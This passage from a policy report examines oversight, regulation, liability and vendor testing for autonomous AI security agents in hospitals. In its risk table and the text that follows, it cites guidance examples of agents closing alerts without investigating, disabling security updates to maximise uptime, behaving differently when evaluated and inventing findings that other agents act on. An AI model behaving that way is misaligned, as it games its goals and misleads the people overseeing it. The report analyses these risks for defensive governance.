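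| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent with a target for closing alerts closes them without investigating |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass errors to one another | One agent invents a finding, and a second isolates a ward because of it |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why the system acted or who was responsible | Three agents share a decision and keep separate, incomplete logs |

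The behaviour category includes agents that follow an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The category also includes agents that behave differently when being evaluated, which would make every test in the earlier sections less reliable.

The structural category is probably the least familiar to a SOC. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a small flaw that makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, others accept them, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises other agents. Because no single bug explains the outcome, the agencies recommend STPA, the hazard analysis used earlier for the blood-test computer, and a companion method,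 CAST, for investigating incidents.

Most of the guidance lists practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The agencies want organisations to fit these practices into their existing security programmes, without creating a separate discipline for AI. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organisation may be able to simplify or drop the task instead.

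The introduction gives the most restrictive advice, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out almost any security agent, because such agents have to read employees' emails and sign-in records. The rest of the document is less strict. It sets out approval rules and temporary credentials for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk work would hardly need. The conclusion recommends *beginning* with low-risk tasks and expanding step by step. The agencies probably mean the restriction as a starting point, but they should have made that clear, because a cautious lawyer and an eager vendor can quote the document to support opposite decisions.

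Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. These priorities help when choosing between two designs. For example, an isolation that expires after four hours will sometimes release a laptop that is still compromised and create more work for analysts. By the agencies' reasoning, the hospital should accept that work, which includes replacing the agent's restriction with a lasting one once an analyst confirms an attack.

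The guidance gives no numbers, such as how many correct actions justify more autonomy, and doesn't identify which of its many practices matter most. It tells organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies, which leaves open how a hospital should divide that accountability with a vendor.

### Response playbooks at machine speed

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published the same month, is much more positive. According to the paper, AI can add capacity when many incidents happen at once by running several playbooks at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

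The two documents are easier to reconcile if the playbooks are fixed scripts. An AI system that picks from ten tested scripts has far less freedom than an agent that plans its own steps, and a script that isolates one laptop can count as a low-risk task even if the SOC's work as a whole is sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate also refers readers to the joint guidance for any agentic system, and limits autonomous actions to small, preapproved and reversible ones.

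Some of the tension remains because neither document defines "high-impact", and small actions can add up to a large one when playbooks run in parallel. If six incidents are open and each playbook isolates 15 laptops, the hospital loses 90 laptops, though no single playbook looks dangerous. Human oversight is also weakest in this situation, because requests arrive faster than anyone can read them. A hospital that wants to follow both documents could let AI choose among fixed playbooks under one shared limit, and restrict agents that write their own plans to investigation and advice.

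### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the requirement does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

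Even then, Article 14 will not require a person to approve each action. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for the biometric identification of individuals. A security agent with standing authority to act, a good undo function and a working stop button could therefore comply.

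Most security agents will probably fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, which it limits to digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hospitals are not on that list. Recital 55, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components.

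The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, applies this to a tool that watches an electricity grid's networks for intruders. The tool is not high-risk, but it only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. The Commission gives no example of an agent that disconnects a grid controller because it suspects an attack. The recital's wording would seem to exclude such an agent because its purpose is purely security, even though a mistake could cut off the power. This leaves a gap, since the exemption depends on a system's purpose and not on the harm it could do by disconnecting equipment.

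Because of the word "solely", a vendor may also lose the exemption if it sells one product to detect both intruders and equipment faults. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in a grid's operation to support decisions about shutdowns.

A general security agent that a hospital buys for its network is not part of a regulated product such as an infusion pump, but a pump manufacturer might build an agent into the pump. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would count a component as safety-related if its failure could endanger people, whatever the provider intended, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Lawmakers thought the existing definition too broad, so the Omnibus, which came into force two months later, narrowed it by tying a "safety function" to the purpose that the provider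 sets. The final guidelines will have to account for that change.

Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Act Update* that those guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. ADVANT Nctm report that, under the guidelines, a general clause excluding high-risk uses won't protect a provider whose marketing promotes them, and having a person in the loop doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Crowell & Moring's statement that the Act already treats high-autonomy agents as high-risk is misleading, because the classification depends mainly on use. Autonomy alone isn't enough, but an agent can fall into the class if its linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. For example, a hospital that used its security agent's records to rate employees' performance could bring the agent under the Act's employment rules.

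Every organisation in the EU that uses AI at work must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, whatever the system's risk class. The Omnibus softened this duty, which had been to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Older law matters more to a hospital. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires large hospitals to report significant incidents, starting with a warning within 24 hours. Its definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, so an agent that shuts down a hospital's services by mistake could trigger the reporting duty.

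### What American policy requires

No US federal law appears to require human approval for a private company's security agent. The nearest thing to a national standard is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used but mostly voluntary guidance. NIST published the draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, for comment on 16 December 2025 as IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, so security agents fall under at least the first two.

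NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the December 2025 version still seems to be the latest. In a discussion paper for a working session in May, NIST (2026) was still weighing how to cover agents. One option was a separate section on privilege misuse, hijacked goals and the difficulty of human oversight. A hospital can use the profile as a checklist, but complying with it proves little because it is an unfinished draft.

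The White House released its cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy comes close to the third position. In the passage Cyber Daily quotes, the administration promises to rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defence and ...". The only qualification in that sentence is "securely", and it includes no test for what counts as secure. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* concludes that the strategy creates no new regulatory obligations for the association's member universities. The same presumably holds for private hospitals, since a strategy is a policy statement, not a regulation.

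Defense Department Directive 3000.09, sometimes cited as an American rule on keeping humans in control of autonomous systems, sets no standard for AI security agents. It governs weapons, and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The January 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The US military may have other rules for cyber agents. The directive never applied to civilian hospitals.

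Government contracts may make some of the advice mandatory. Crowell & Moring expects the joint guidance to influence the Defense Department's planned security requirements for the AI it buys. A clause proposed for federal AI contracts would require contractors to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data. Vendors that change their products to win government contracts may offer the same terms to hospitals.

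| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a hospital's security agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Probably nothing, if the agent does only security work |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | Binding now | Support training for staff who use the agent |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Report serious disruption, including disruption the agent causes |
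| European Commission's classification guidelines | Draft, not binding | Evidence of how regulators may read the AI Act |
| Joint guidance and *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* | Advice | Start with low-risk, reversible actions |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Early draft, voluntary | A checklist |
| US cyber strategy | Government policy | Encouragement to adopt, with no duties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the US military | Nothing |

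Advice can still have legal consequences. If a hospital's agent injures a patient, a court may ask what a careful hospital would have done, and a lawyer will probably cite the joint guidance. General duties also apply. American hospitals, for example, must keep electronic patient records available as well as confidential, and an agent that wrongly isolates the records server affects their availability.

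### Who pays for a wrong action

Four parties may have contributed to a wrongful containment. A sensible division would make each answer for what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | Errors it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Detectors, default settings, release testing, the stop button | A faulty update, or a limit that fails to hold |
| Model developer | How the model behaves and when it changes | An unannounced change that alters the agent's decisions |
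| Managed service | Monitoring and response on the hospital's behalf | An action outside the agreed list, or a page that nobody answers |
| Operator (the hospital) | Which authority to grant, the inventory, the fallback plan | A clinical computer listed as an office laptop |

Contracts often divide the cost differently. At the time of the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's standard terms capped its liability at roughly the fees a customer had paid. They also included a warning that its products were not designed for settings that need fail-safe performance, including life support. Such terms are common in the software industry.

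Suppose the hospital group pays a vendor $400,000 under a contract with a similar cap, and the vendor's agent causes an outage that costs $5 million. The hospital group can recover at most $400,000, or 8% of its loss. The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent the outage. A $1 million test that would have prevented it would save the two parties $5 million between them, but would save the vendor only $400,000 in compensation to this customer. Vendors do have an argument for caps, since one faulty update can hit thousands of customers at once, and few companies could pay for all the damage or insure against it. A higher cap for actions the agent takes without approval would be a reasonable compromise.

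Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike is the best-known test of these terms. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after the outage and sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike blamed much of the delay on Delta's own recovery and argued that any damages should be in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 the judge, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was liable, let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which might fall outside the cap.

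The negligence claim depends partly on Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have exposed the fault. Few errors by a security agent will be that clear. If a vendor discloses that its agent is wrong 1% of the time and the agent then isolates the wrong server, the vendor can reply that the customer accepted this risk. A hospital would have a better claim if the agent broke a limit the vendor had promised, for instance by isolating 400 laptops when the limit was 40.

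The trespass claim raises the question of what the customer authorised, which matters even more for autonomous agents. Delta alleged that it had switched off automatic updates but received this one anyway. Similar disputes could arise when a vendor adds new powers to an agent and turns them on by default. A hospital should keep a dated record of every setting it approved, and its contract should require the vendor to get consent before allowing the agent to take any new kind of action.

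Unlike the hospital, patients have no contract with the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and in some cases from the maker of a defective component, which might include a model developer. A contract cannot exclude this liability. The directive does not compensate organisations for business losses, so the hospital would still depend on its contract.

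Customising an agent shifts responsibility towards the customer. If the hospital writes the instructions, picks the model and removes an approval step, the vendor can fairly argue that the hospital designed the part that failed. A managed service provider can make a similar argument if the hospital insisted on the settings. The vendor usually holds most of the evidence needed to test these arguments, so the hospital should secure a contractual right to the agent's logs, the model version and the vendor's findings after any serious error.

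Inside the hospital, the Australian Signals Directorate's advice could lead to unfair blame. It recommends that accountability for outcomes remain with "the human cyber defender". This is reasonable for the senior security leaders the document addresses, but it would be wrong to apply it to an analyst who had one minute to object to an action by a system that someone else bought and configured. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Whoever signed for each stage of the agent's authority should answer for that decision.

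### Independent testing, shared reports and published error rates

An independent laboratory could test security agents on cases the vendor did not choose. This would help most with features that work the same way everywhere. A laboratory can check whether the stop button halts queued actions, whether the agent can exceed its limits, and whether staff can release a device when the console is down. Accuracy is harder to certify because it depends on each customer's network. Vendors may also tune their products to a known test, and a certificate may describe a model the vendor has since replaced.

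Official standards for such testing are mostly missing. According to the European Parliament's timeline, one harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Flaws in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate agents reliably, according to the joint guidance. Independent tests can rule out bad products, but the hospital still needs its own shadow trial.

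Shared incident reports address the main problem more directly, because they let one hospital learn from another's mistake. In the earlier example, 1,000 organisations together would have a serious accident every 20 days. If they reported only one in 20, the first report would come after about 400 days, which is slow but much sooner than the 55 years a single organisation would take to have its own accident.

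A useful report would state what the agent did, which kind of device it acted on, what evidence misled it, how long staff took to notice and undo the action, and which version was running. It should also include near misses and the total number of actions, because readers can't calculate an error rate from a list of accidents alone. Some details would have to stay within a trusted group for a time, because attackers could use them to fool the agent again.

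Organisations have good reasons to stay silent about errors, because a report may help a patient's lawyer or embarrass a vendor. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and in most cases the US aviation regulator doesn't use them to punish the person who reported. This protection is easier to trust because NASA is not the regulator. No similar system seems to exist for security agents.

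Governments have begun to work on rules and responsibility for errors. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The agency uses "SI" for "super intelligence" and counts malfunctions and unintended actions as incidents, as well as attacks. It lists sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. The need to clarify those responsibilities suggests that this work is at an early stage. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, so the requirement won't cover most security agents.

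Published error rates would help buyers if vendors gave enough detail. One wrong containment in 100 and 100 in 10,000 are both 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5% in the first case and only about 1.2% in the second. Vendors should therefore publish the number of actions behind each rate. They should also give separate rates for laptops, servers and accounts, and explain who decided which actions were wrong. They should report missed attacks too, because a vendor could otherwise lower its error rate by acting only on the most obvious intrusions.

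If only one vendor published all this, it might look worse than a competitor that published nothing. Large buyers could remove that disadvantage by demanding the same figures from every vendor. A group of hospitals that buys software together would probably be more likely to get those figures than a single hospital.

### Questions to put to a vendor

The Australian Signals Directorate ends its guidance with two lists of questions for vendors. It warns against treating a vendor's claims, a demonstration or a small trial as proof that a tool will work in practice, so the best answers are ones a buyer can check. The questions below are the most relevant to an agent that acts without human approval. The second column adds to the agency's notes.

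| The agency's question, in brief | What a useful answer would contain |
|---|---|
| How do you test performance in real operations? | Results on live networks, with the number of actions and missed attacks |
| Which features are ready for production, and which are planned? | A list of the actions the agent can take today without approval |
| What technical controls define where the AI cannot operate? | Limits that software outside the model enforces, and a chance to try to break them |
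| What happens if the AI fails or has low confidence? | A demonstration with the model switched off |
| Which outside models and services does it depend on? | The model's name and version, and a notice period before any change |
| Can you reconstruct its inputs and decisions after an incident? | A complete log from a real case, including an error |
| Who is accountable when it makes an error? | The contract clause, the cap and a named contact |

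The question about accountability is the most important and the easiest to evade. A vendor may be right that "the customer remains in control" and still not say who pays for errors. INFORMS recommends asking every vendor what its systems can do autonomously and what constrains them, because the answer shows how much of the buyer's risk depends on the vendor's engineering.

The agency's lists leave out three questions that are important because of the failures described earlier. How many of the agent's actions did customers reverse last year? Will the vendor ask before it gives the agent new powers or changes a default? Has the agent ever acted on a device that a customer had excluded, and if so, what did the vendor tell its other customers?

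A vendor may refuse to answer some of these questions for good reasons, such as protecting another customer. The hospital can still take the uncertainty into account when deciding what the agent may do without approval. If the vendor won't disclose how often its agent wrongly disables accounts, the hospital can require approval for disabling accounts but let the agent isolate laptops without approval, because the hospital has its own results for laptop isolation.
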